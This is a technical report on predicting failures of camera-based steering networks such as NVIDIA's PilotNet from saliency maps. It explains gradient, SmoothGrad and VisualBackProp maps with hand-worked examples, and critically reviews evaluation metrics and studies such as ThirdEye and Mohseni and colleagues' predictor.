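# Using saliency maps to predict failures of camera-based driving models

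## Camera-based driving models and what counts as predicting a failure

A camera-based driving model is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras, sometimes together with other inputs, into steering commands or a planned path. A saliency map is an array the size of the camera image that scores how much each pixel or region influenced the model's output at that moment. Engineers first used these maps to check that a network was steering by the road rather than the surrounding scenery. Since 2019, researchers have also tried using them to warn of failures. A separate program, the failure predictor, computes a score from the maps while the car drives and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit.

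Most of this work up to 2024 used small steering networks, especially one designed by NVIDIA. The studies define failure differently, so their scores are often not comparable.

### Learning to steer by imitation

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) introduced NVIDIA's network as DAVE-2, after an earlier robot-car project called DAVE. NVIDIA later renamed it PilotNet, and other researchers use both names.

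The network learns by imitation. Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a recorder took the human driver's steering from the car's data network. By March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of such driving, by day and night, in clear weather, fog, snow and rain. Each training example pairs one image, x, with the steering that the human applied, y. The team wrote steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because the radius itself becomes infinite on a straight road. A straight road gives 0, and a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives −0.02. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average squared difference between its output f(x) and the human's steering as small as possible:

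(1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

No one labels lane lines or road edges in the training images. Training strengthens whatever visual features help the model reproduce the recorded steering. Engineers cannot tell from the steering record which features those are, so they want a saliency map after training.

PilotNet is small, with about 250,000 adjustable weights. A fixed first layer normalises the image, and five convolutional layers follow. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly every patch matches each filter, which produces a stack of image-like grids. The first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 filters and move them two cells at a time, which roughly halves the height and width of the grid. The last two use 3 by 3 filters and move them one cell at a time. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from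 the layer before, then reduce the last stack of grids to one steering value.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that human drivers keep fairly close to the middle of the lane, so their recordings rarely show how the road looks from a car that has strayed. A small steering error puts the car in that position, where the model's next output is likely to be worse, and the car drifts off course. To correct this, the team added images from the left and right cameras, and images warped to look shifted or rotated, each paired with a steering value that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

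With that system, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) still thought such a system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, up from about 10 km for early versions.

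The 2020 version of PilotNet outputs a planned path instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller follows that path. The same steering angle sends different cars along different paths, depending on the vehicle and the slope and surface of the road, and it doesn't show where the car will be a few seconds later. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, note that camera-based planners now generally output waypoints, a series of positions for the car to pass through.

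Driving models from 2025 and 2026 also usually take images from several cameras around the car, and many use transformers, networks that can relate each element of the input to every other. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies three such models, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. All three hold separate internal representations of other road users, the road layout and the car's own intended motion. A saliency map that explains one steering value from one image cannot be applied to these models unchanged, because someone must first choose which camera and which part of the planned path it should explain.

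### Three targets under one name

Predicting a failure can mean three different things in the literature. Some methods predict the steering error on the current frame, which is the difference between the model's output and what a human driver would do at that instant. Others detect out-of-distribution input, meaning images unlike those in the training data. A third group predicts a future event, such as leaving the road within the next three seconds.

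Suppose a model trained only in clear weather drives along a straight road, enters fog and comes to a bend that it fails to detect. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Time | Situation | Steering error | Familiar input? | Off the road within 3 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Straight road, clear air | 0.5° | Yes | No |
| 5 s | Straight road, fog | 0.5° | No | No |
| 10 s | Straight road, fog, bend just ahead | 0.5° | No | Yes |
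| 11 s | In the bend, fog | 9° | No | Yes |
| 12.5 s | Car leaves the road | | | |

At 5 seconds, only a detector of unfamiliar input can raise an alarm. If the fog lifts before the bend, the detector will have correctly flagged the image as unfamiliar, but its alarm will have been a false warning of failure. At 10 seconds, the car is 2.5 seconds from leaving the road, but its steering is still correct because a human would also be holding the wheel straight. Even a perfect predictor of current error therefore raises no alarm until the bend begins, 1.5 seconds before the car leaves the road.

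On other drives, different combinations of the targets occur. A patch of tar may throw the steering off by nine degrees for a single frame, but the following frames correct it before the car moves sideways, so the large error has no consequence. A badly trained model may also miss a bend in bright sunshine on a road that was in its training data, which produces an error and an accident without an unfamiliar image.

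In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed driving by itself in a new town. Among the better half of the models, the correlation had an absolute value of only 0.39. Of two models with similar prediction accuracy, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Errors that scatter to left and right tend to cancel, so the car wobbles around the correct path, whereas a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. One large mistake at a turn can also cause a crash, but averaging over thousands of frames hides it.

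These correlations use averages per model, so they do not directly measure how well the error on one frame predicts a failure a few seconds later. The choice of error measure also explains some of the weakness. Absolute error reached 0.61, better than squared error, but squared error rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues included views from side cameras, which resemble what a car sees when it drifts off course. Aich and colleagues ran a harder test, with 82 model variants on longer city routes and a driving score that also penalises collisions and traffic violations. Two refined error measures that had reached about 0.65 in the earlier study fell to 0.22 and 0.56.

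A method can compute one of these quantities and be tested on another. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to predict failures from saliency maps, calculates, among other things, how much a map differs from those of normal driving. It counts an alarm as a success if it comes one to three seconds before the car leaves the track. The experiment therefore has to establish that unfamiliar maps predict these events. Liang and colleagues train their predictor on the events directly, using frames from the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. They explicitly distinguish this target from whether the scene is unusual.

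### Faults from outside and faults inside the model

Stocco and colleagues also distinguish failures by cause, using two categories from ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for automated driving functions. "External unknown" conditions are events that training did not prepare the model for, such as a new type of road or unseen weather. "Internal uncertain" conditions are defects of the model itself, such as poor training data or an ill-chosen network design.

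They tested both kinds of fault in a simulator originally made for the online school Udacity, using a DAVE-2 network (theirs has five fully connected layers, not three) that had learned to drive in sunshine. To test external faults, they drove it round the track in rain, snow, fog and darkness, for 51 laps in all. To test internal faults, they used mutants, which are driving models in which a program had deliberately introduced a mistake, such as wrongly labelled training images or a bad learning rate. The mutants drove in sunshine. The team discarded those that failed consistently, since there is no use in predicting the failures of a model that cannot drive at all. Mutants caused about two thirds of the 349 remaining failures.

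One mutant drove straight off the road at a right-hand bend in good weather. A detector that compares camera images with the training images has little evidence of such a failure, because the images are ordinary until the car has left the road. Much of the case for using saliency maps is that they come from the driving model, so a fault in the model can in principle alter them even when the scene is normal.

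Outside the simulator, it is harder to separate unseen conditions from faults inside the model. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, NVIDIA's engineers tuned PilotNet with recordings of the course made during an unusually rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. Retraining on the spot with new recordings fixed both problems. One could attribute these failures to unseen conditions or to inadequate training data, which Stocco and colleagues list among the faults inside the model. The answer depends on which conditions the developer meant the car to handle. Mislabelled data is a clearer case of an inside fault. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that a few wrongly labelled stretches of video could create unexpected ways of failing, and mutants imitate this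 kind of fault.

### Recall, precision, F3 and AUROC

To score a predictor, researchers cut each drive into short windows and check whether its alarms fall in the ones that precede a failure. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) uses windows of one second before each failure. An alarm in such a window counts as a true positive, and a missing alarm counts as a false negative. False positives are alarms raised during laps in normal, sunny conditions.

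Take 10,000 windows of driving, of which 100 come just before a failure. A predictor warns in 80 of these, and it also warns in 5 per cent of the safe ones:

| | Failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall (R) is the share of failures that had a warning: 80/100, or 0.80. Precision (P) is the share of warnings that a failure followed: 80/575, or about 0.14. The F3 score combines them in a way that favours recall:

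F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The F3 score here is 0.54. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would be 0.24. Stocco and colleagues and Grewal and colleagues both prefer F3 because a missed failure can lead to a crash, while a false alarm is mostly an annoyance.

In this example, the predictor's accuracy, the share of windows it classified correctly, is 94.9 per cent. A predictor that never warns would reach 99 per cent. Failures are even rarer in real driving. At 100 km/h, PilotNet's 500 km between takeovers last five hours, or 18,000 seconds, and only the last three seconds call for a warning. A predictor that never warns would be right 99.98 per cent of the time. Accuracy is misleading for the driving models themselves too, since nearly all recorded driving is uneventful. In tests by Codevilla and colleagues on real dashboard video, one network chose the correct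 action 78 per cent of the time overall but 32 per cent of the time in turns.

Precision and F3 can also mislead, because both depend on how many safe windows the testers include. If the same predictor is tested on 100 windows before failures and only 100 safe ones, it produces 80 true alarms and 5 false ones. Its precision rises from 0.14 to 0.94 and its F3 from 0.54 to 0.81, although the predictor is unchanged. A program that always warns would get an even higher F3 on this balanced test, 0.91. A high F3 therefore means little unless the reader knows the proportion of safe windows in the test.

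AUROC does not depend on the mix of failure and safe cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting half. If three failure cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.3, the failure case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC needs no alarm limit, it is handy for comparing methods, but it also does not show how often a driver would hear a false alarm. If the predictor in the table gave every window a score of either one or zero, its AUROC would be 0.875, but about six in seven of its warnings would be false.

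## How a saliency map is computed from a driving network

A driving model computes a steering value f(x) from a camera image x. In the saliency map M of x, the entry Mᵢⱼ is a score for how much the pixel in row i and column j influences f(x).

A pixel's influence can reasonably mean how much the steering would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, or how much of the current steering value came from that pixel. Gradient methods measure the first, and VisualBackProp, which NVIDIA developed for its steering networks, is meant to measure the second. The two differ for a black pixel in a model that multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. The pixel's brightness is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output, but brightening it would still change the output.

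### Gaze maps and attention weights

Researchers also use the words "saliency" and "attention" for maps of where human drivers look. In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict such maps from road images, using eye-tracking data recorded for videos of braking events. The network outputs a 64 by 64 grid of probabilities, and on test images it reached a correlation of 0.60 with the human gaze maps. This calculation doesn't use a driving model, so replacing the car's driving model with a faulty one would not change the predicted gaze map for a given frame. The map therefore could not reveal the fault by itself.

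In this report, a saliency map is made after the driving model has computed its steering, and it describes what the model did with the image. In *Visual Attention for Behavioral Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (2018), by contrast, a network predicts a human-style attention map before the agent computes any steering, and that map becomes part of the agent's input.

Saliency maps can be compared with maps of human gaze. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched traffic on a screen fitted with an eye tracker. The researchers blurred the recorded gaze points into maps and compared them with saliency maps from a network that anticipates accidents. A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because a driver may glance at a child on the pavement without turning the wheel, while a lane-keeping network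 steers correctly by the kerb.

Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, or inside some older networks, that set how much one element uses information from another. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, build what they call saliency maps from the raw attention weights of an object detector. But a weight is only one factor in what a location contributes, because the network multiplies it by a vector of feature values from that location. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, about eight times as long.

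*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) corrects for this by multiplying attention by the length of the feature vector, and it uses gradients to tie the result to a particular driving action. Stocco and colleagues call their gradient-based saliency maps "attention maps", although their DAVE-2 network has no attention weights.

### The plain gradient

The gradient map goes back to work on image classifiers by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a model that is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x + b. In that case the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the output. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but for images very close to a given image x₀ it behaves almost like one:

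f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σ gₖ (xₖ − x₀ₖ), where gₖ = ∂f/∂xₖ at x₀

The slope gₖ takes the place of the weight. It is the change in steering per unit of change in the brightness value xₖ. A colour image has three such values for each pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the slope with the largest absolute size:

Mᵢⱼ = max over colours c of |∂f/∂xᵢⱼ꜀|

Software finds all the slopes with one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out how each weight affects the error. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. A model with a single steering output has only one value to explain, but a classifier has a score for each class, so someone must choose which to explain. For a model that plans a path, one could choose the sideways position of the waypoint two seconds ahead.

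A made-up network small enough to calculate by hand shows the procedure. Its image is a row of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9

The first convolutional layer looks at pixels 1 and 2 together, then at pixels 3 and 4. It has two filters. An edge filter computes right pixel minus left pixel and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.4 for the left pair and 0.8 for the right pair. A brightness filter adds the two pixels, which gives 0.8 and 1.0. The second layer adds the edge value and half the brightness value at each position, so its outputs are 0.8 on the left and 1.3 on the right. The last layer turns these into steering, in degrees to the right:

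steering = 10 × left + 1 × right = 8 + 1.3 = 9.3°

Brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 raises the left edge value and the left brightness value by 0.01 each, which raises the second layer's left output by 0.015 and the steering by 0.15°. The slope is therefore 15. Brightening pixel 1 lowers the edge value but raises the brightness value, and its slope is −5. The slopes for pixels 3 and 4 are −0.5 and 1.5. The map shows the absolute values of these slopes, which are 5, 15, 0.5 and 1.5 for pixels 1 to 4. Steering is most affected by pixel 2 and barely affected by the right half of the image.

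Taking the absolute value of each slope removes its sign, so two lane markings that push the steering in opposite directions can look equally bright, and the map doesn't show which way the car will turn. The map can still highlight lane markings on a straight road, where the steering is 0. The slopes there are generally not 0, because moving a marking would still change the output.

Gradients can also understate a feature's importance, a problem that *SmoothGrad* (2017) discusses as saturation. Suppose a network responds fully once a lane marking is clearly visible. Making the marking slightly brighter then doesn't change the output, so the gradient is near zero, even though painting over the marking might send the car off the road.

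### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled because the slopes can change abruptly between nearly identical images. In the small network, if pixels 1 and 2 have brightness 0.50 and 0.49, the edge filter's result is negative and the network replaces it with zero. Only the brightness filter responds, so both slopes are 5. If pixel 2 rises to 0.51, the edge filter switches on and the slopes jump to −5 and 15. The two frames look the same to the eye but produce clearly different maps, and a real network has thousands of such switches.

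SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εₖ), with k = 1, …, n and εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The program draws a separate value from it for each pixel. Users usually state σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values. With 20 per cent noise and brightness from 0 to 255, σ is 51, which makes the image quite grainy.

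In the small network, this much noise switches the edge filter on in about half of the copies. The slope of pixel 2 is 15 in those copies and 5 in the others, so it averages about 10, and a tiny change in the original image no longer makes this average jump. The slope of pixel 1 is −5 in half of the copies and 5 in the other half. A SmoothGrad program that averages the signed slopes gives pixel 1 a score near zero, while one that takes absolute values first gives it 5.

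Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies and 20 per cent noise for their failure predictor, and credited these settings to the original paper, *SmoothGrad*. In that paper, noise of 10 to 20 per cent worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. The library that Stocco and colleagues used, tf-keras-vis, defaults to 20 per cent noise but zero copies, which produces the plain gradient, according to its documentation, *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*. The *SmoothGrad* documentation for Xplique, another library, recommends about 20 per cent noise and gives an example with 50 copies and 15 per cent noise.

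The number of noisy copies matters more for a failure predictor than for a person looking at the map. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same frame give slightly different maps, and a predictor that measures how much the map changes between frames will also pick up this random variation. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, to about 22 per cent of its single-copy size with 20 copies and 14 per cent with 50, but each copy needs its own gradient calculation.

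Random noise can also push very bright and very dark pixels to values that no camera can deliver. If a white lane marking is already at maximum brightness, for example, the noise pushes it above the maximum in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps, up to 12.62 per cent, to such values. It studied image classification, but the problem may also affect road images, which contain plenty of white paint, glare and deep shadow. SmoothGrad averages the model's sensitivity over all the noisy copies of a frame, and these values make some of the copies unlike any image in the training data.

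### VisualBackProp: multiplying the feature maps back together

In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) wanted a debugging tool that could run in real time in a test car. Their method uses feature maps, the grids of filter responses from the convolutional layers, and computes no gradients. Early layers have finer grids than deep layers but, the team reasoned, contain more information that is irrelevant to the task. Multiplying the maps together keeps the fine detail only where the deep layers also respond.

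The steps are:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps, after negative values have become zero, into a single grid.
2. Scale the deepest averaged grid up to the size of the grid one layer earlier. Each cell's value spreads over the patch of cells that the filter covered, and values add up where patches overlap.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Scale the product up again, multiply it by the next earlier grid, and continue in this way until the result is the size of the image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

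In the small network, the first layer's averages are (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 on the left and (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.9 on the right. The second layer has one feature map, with values 0.8 and 1.3. Both layers have two positions, so the second grid needs no enlargement before the multiplication:

left: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

right: 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17

Each position covers two pixels, so the image-sized map is 0.48, 0.48, 1.17, 1.17. Dividing by the largest value gives 0.41, 0.41, 1 and 1. VisualBackProp highlights the right half of the image, which is almost irrelevant according to the gradient map.

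The disagreement comes from the last layer, which multiplies the left output by 10 and the right output by 1. VisualBackProp never uses these numbers. Swapping them changes the steering from 9.3° to 13.8° and reverses the gradient map, while the VisualBackProp map stays as it was:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient map, largest value set to 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
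| Gradient map after the swap | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| VisualBackProp map | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| VisualBackProp map after the swap | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

If both numbers were zero, the car would always steer straight ahead, but the map would be the same. In PilotNet, VisualBackProp leaves out the three fully connected layers, so a fault confined to those layers would not change the map of a given image. For the same reason, a model with several outputs, such as steering and speed, has only one VisualBackProp map for all of them.

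The method simplifies the convolutional layers as well. Bojarski and colleagues treat the network as a system of paths along which a pixel's value flows to the last convolutional layer. Without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its filter results, a pixel X with value γ(X) contributes

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ over paths (product of the weights on the path)

They prove that VisualBackProp instead computes, up to a constant factor c,

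φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ over paths (product of the activations on the path)

An activation is a single filter response in a feature map. The worked example leaves out the factor γ(X), the pixel's own brightness. A weight can be negative, meaning that the pixel suppresses a later feature, but an activation cannot, so a path that suppresses a feature may count the same as one that strengthens it. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two formulas give similar results when filters are small, but they left for later work whether the formulas rank pixels in nearly the same order. Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, before the steering output.

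Despite these omissions, the maps often look sensible on trained networks, probably because training shapes the convolutional layers and the steering layers together. Filters that respond strongly in the deep layers are mostly ones that the steering layers have learned to use, though a badly trained model may not show this tendency. Later tests on image classifiers found that some other saliency methods are also partly insensitive to the model's weights.

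These omissions also make VisualBackProp fast. The model has already computed the feature maps to steer, so VisualBackProp needs no extra run of the network. It processes one averaged grid per layer instead of the dozens of feature maps the network processes, and it scales the grids up with filters whose weights are all 1. On a laptop graphics processor, a map took 2.0 milliseconds on average. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes the output value backwards through the network, took 24.6 milliseconds and gave similar-looking maps.

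To test VisualBackProp on roads, the team trained two networks on 190,000 images from a public Udacity driving dataset and kept another 20,000 for testing. Maps made at intervals during training increasingly highlighted the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right marking. The team judged the maps by eye, noting that there was no standard way to measure their quality.

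### Shifting and masking the highlighted regions

To check whether the regions highlighted by a saliency map actually control the steering, one has to change them and see what the model does. A map that highlights lane markings looks convincing because people know that lane markings matter, whether or not the model uses them. In 2017 Bojarski and colleagues ran this test on PilotNet. They marked every pixel with a VisualBackProp score above a threshold and widened the marked regions by 30 pixels, because units in the deeper layers respond to areas larger than the highlighted spots. They then made three altered versions of each image by shifting only the marked regions sideways, only the background, or the whole image.

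If the whole scene moves left, the lane appears further left and PilotNet should steer that way. Across 200 images, the median change in steering grew in proportion to the size of the shift. Moving only the regions marked by the saliency map changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, while moving only the background changed it much less. For images of this kind, the maps found regions that control the steering, even though the method does not use the steering value.

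However, Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of the image the widened regions covered, and they did not move randomly chosen regions of the same size for comparison. If the marked part included most of the road and the background was mainly sky and distant scenery, a much cruder map might also have passed the test.

The same year, Kim and Canny tested single regions in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, using a steering network with built-in attention weights. Five convolutional layers turn the image into a 10-by-20 grid of locations, each with 64 feature values. For every frame, the network computes weights for the 200 locations that add up to 1, and multiplies the features at each location by its weight. A recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame, then computes the steering.

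The data came from three datasets of driving in California, which together contain more than 1.2 million frames and about 16 hours of video. Adding attention barely changed the steering error. On the Comma.ai recordings, the average test error was 2.44° to 2.56° with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54° for a network with the same convolutional layers but no attention. On the Udacity recordings, it was 4.15° to 4.19° with attention and 4.12° without.

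Kim and Canny then tested whether the regions with high attention weights affected the network's output. They enlarged the grid of weights to image size, scattered 500 random points over it, with more points where the weights were higher, and used a clustering program to group the points into blobs. For each blob, they set the pixels inside it to zero, ran the network again and compared the results. They counted a blob as spurious if removing it made no difference. On the Comma.ai dataset, 62 per cent of the blobs were spurious, compared with 58 per cent on a smaller set of highway recordings.

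More than half of the regions that an attention map highlighted had no noticeable effect on the steering. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to let through anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and later layers then detect no sign there. A weight near zero shows that a location had little effect, since almost nothing from it gets through, but a high weight shows only that the location could have influenced the steering. The experiment did not test gradient maps or VisualBackProp, so the result applies only to attention weights.

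Masking also has weaknesses. A black patch in the middle of a road is unfamiliar to the model, which may react to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. Kim and Canny also describe their criterion in two ways, as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. These give different results when the model is making a mistake. If a strip of tar is causing the model to steer off course, masking it changes the output but makes the steering more accurate. A filter that keeps only regions whose masking reduces accuracy would therefore discard the region that caused the error.

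Neither experiment was designed to study failures, and their results describe average behaviour. A median over 200 images would hardly change if the maps were wrong in ten of them. Frames from just before a failure are also so rare that a random sample of this size would probably contain none. A failure predictor needs maps that look different before failures than during safe driving, but both experiments measured whether the steering changes when part of the image does. A model that follows a tar seam off the road would pass the shifting test, because its steering would change when the seam was shifted.

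The VisualBackProp paper of 2016 contains one early hint of a link between maps and errors. In a sharp turn, one of the test networks was wrong by 20.74°, and its map showed poor visual cues. Bojarski and colleagues described this as a correlation between high error and low-quality cues, but their example was a single picture they had selected. In another set of three frames, the network's maps highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings, with errors of 7.72°, 3.17° and only 0.72°.

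## Training a second network to predict the steering error

A recording of human driving includes the driver's steering for every frame, so researchers can run a driving model on the recording and calculate its error on thousands of frames. They can then train a second network to predict these errors from saliency maps, and use it to estimate the driving model's error when there is no human steering to compare against. Nobody has to define a bad saliency map in advance. If the maps that accompany large errors differ consistently from other maps, the second network may learn the difference.

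The earliest predictors of this kind took camera images as input. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one in a racing simulator. It predicted whether the driving model's steering would differ by more than a set limit from that of a reference driver, a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated track. When the predictor flagged a frame as exceeding the limit, the reference driver took over. They also used the predictor to reduce labelling, since only flagged frames needed a steering value from the reference driver.

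### Camera images and handing over to the driver

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to real roads. Their data was about 150,000 short sequences of video, steering wheel angle and speed from a car in Switzerland, divided into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part, used its errors on the second to train the failure predictor, and tested both on the third. The second part is necessary because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, and a predictor trained on those smaller errors would underestimate how often the model fails.

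The driving model takes four video frames a quarter of a second apart, together with recent steering and speed, and outputs the current steering wheel angle and speed. Its average steering error was 3.66°. The failure predictor has the same design except for its last layers, so it receives recent steering and speed as well as images.

To label the data, the team compared the model's steering angle Âₜ and speed Ŝₜ with the human's values, Aₜ and Sₜ, at each moment t:

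gₜ = 1 if |Aₜ − Âₜ| ≥ Tₐ or |Sₜ − Ŝₜ| ≥ Tₛ, and 0 otherwise

A scene counts as "Hazardous" if g equals 1 at any step between the present and two seconds later, and as "Safe" otherwise. The predictor can therefore warn up to two seconds ahead, but it predicts a disagreement with the human driver, which may not lead to an accident. The team trained three versions, with limits for steering and speed ranging from a strict 5° and 2 km/h to a loose 10° and 5 km/h.

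They then calculated what would happen if a human drove the scenes with the highest predicted risk. For comparison, they handed over the same share of driving at regular intervals. The table shows the percentage gain in safety over regular handovers:

| Share of driving done by the human | Limits 5° and 2 km/h | Limits 7° and 3 km/h | Limits 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
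| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues give no formula for this gain, but the figures fit a comparison of how many failures remain under each method. Handing over 40 per cent of the driving at regular intervals should leave about 60 per cent of the failures. With the loosest limits, a gain of 349.9 per cent would then mean that 60/4.499, or about 13 per cent, of the failures remained when the predictor was used. With the strictest limits, about 44 per cent would have remained.

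The team attributes the smaller gains under strict limits to noise in the recorded steering and speed. Strict limits also make failures more common, so choosing a fixed number of scenes can remove only a smaller share of them. If 15 of 100 scenes are hazardous, a perfect choice of ten scenes removes two thirds of the failures, but if 60 are hazardous, it removes only a sixth.

The predictor also did better than a method that hands over when the driving model is most uncertain. However, the calculation assumes that the human takes over immediately and never makes a mistake, because the recorded human driving is correct by definition.

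Many of the failures occurred at intersections, partly because the driving model had no information about where the driver wanted to go. If the model goes straight on and the human turns left, both may be driving safely, but the case is labelled "Hazardous". Hecker and colleagues also found failures in sharp corners, in congested traffic and in streets with many pedestrians. A predictor can do well on such data by recognising difficult places, without using information about how the driving model processes the image.

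### From images to saliency maps

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang gave the second network a saliency map instead of the camera image. They presented the results at a workshop and called them preliminary.

Their driving model was PilotNet, trained on 54,000 frames from one front camera. They converted the frames to greyscale, cropped them to the top half and resized them to 102 by 364 pixels. They used no navigation data and no shifted or rotated images like those in NVIDIA's training set. The model's average error grew as the road became more curved, and it performed poorly at intersections and in sharp turns.

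For each frame, the team computed a saliency map with VisualBackProp and recorded the steering error:

target = PilotNet's steering angle − human's steering angle

The failure predictor was a second network with PilotNet's design. It received the saliency map, in greyscale and at the same size as the camera image, and learned to predict the steering error. It did not receive PilotNet's steering value.

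Mohseni and colleagues used a weakly trained PilotNet because a highly accurate model would make too few errors for the second network to learn from. They also had to copy PilotNet's convolutional layers into the second network before its training would start properly. They suggested that saliency maps may be less informative than camera images, and so harder to learn from without the copied layers. The second network therefore started with filters learned from road images, although its own input was saliency maps.

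To test the predictor, the team defined an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe frames that it caught. They did the same for a second network trained on camera images:

| Steering wheel angle | Caught with saliency maps | Caught with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

Mohseni and colleagues concluded that saliency maps outperform raw images. In the table, the difference is large in gentle steering, small in moderate turns and absent in sharp turns. Gentle steering matters because it makes up most driving on main roads. But the overall advantage depends on how many of the unsafe frames fell into each range, which they do not report.

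They also compared their table with the results of Hecker and colleagues and took this as a sign that saliency maps predict failure better. The comparison is weak evidence because the two teams used different driving models and recordings, and Hecker and colleagues counted speed errors and looked two seconds ahead. The measures also differed, since one team reported the share of errors caught and the other reported the gain from handing over a fixed share of the driving.

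### A higher catch rate through more warnings

The table contains only recall. Mohseni and colleagues report no false alarms, and without them a higher catch rate may only mean that the predictor warns more often. The counts below are invented. They assume 10,000 frames of gentle steering, of which 500 have an error above five degrees:

| Predictor | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
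| Camera images | 90 (18%) | 190 | 0.32 |
| Saliency maps, if they separate errors better | 210 (42%) | 190 | 0.53 |
| Saliency maps, if the network mostly warns more often | 210 (42%) | 1,900 | 0.10 |
| Alarm on a random 42% of frames | 210 (42%) | 3,990 | 0.05 |

The published figures of 42 and 18 per cent fit either version of the saliency predictor. With the first version, maps are clearly better, but with the second, the image-trained network might produce the same result if its alarm threshold were lowered.

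Such a difference could easily arise by accident. A network that predicts errors from weak evidence tends to predict values near the average. Suppose that on four frames the image-trained network predicts errors of 1°, 2°, 3° and 4°, while the map-trained network predicts 2°, 4°, 6° and 8°. Both put the frames in the same order, so their AUROC is identical. But with an alarm limit of 5°, the map-trained network raises two alarms and the image-trained network raises none. Halving the limit for the image-trained network to 2.5° would remove the difference.

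One result counts against this explanation. Mohseni and colleagues report that the map-trained network's predicted errors were also closer on average to the true errors, and a network that merely exaggerated would usually be less accurate. But this average covers all frames, most of which probably had small errors, so it doesn't show how the two networks compare at equal false alarm rates. Settling the question would require setting both alarm limits so that, say, 5 per cent of safe frames trigger a warning, and then comparing the catch rates.

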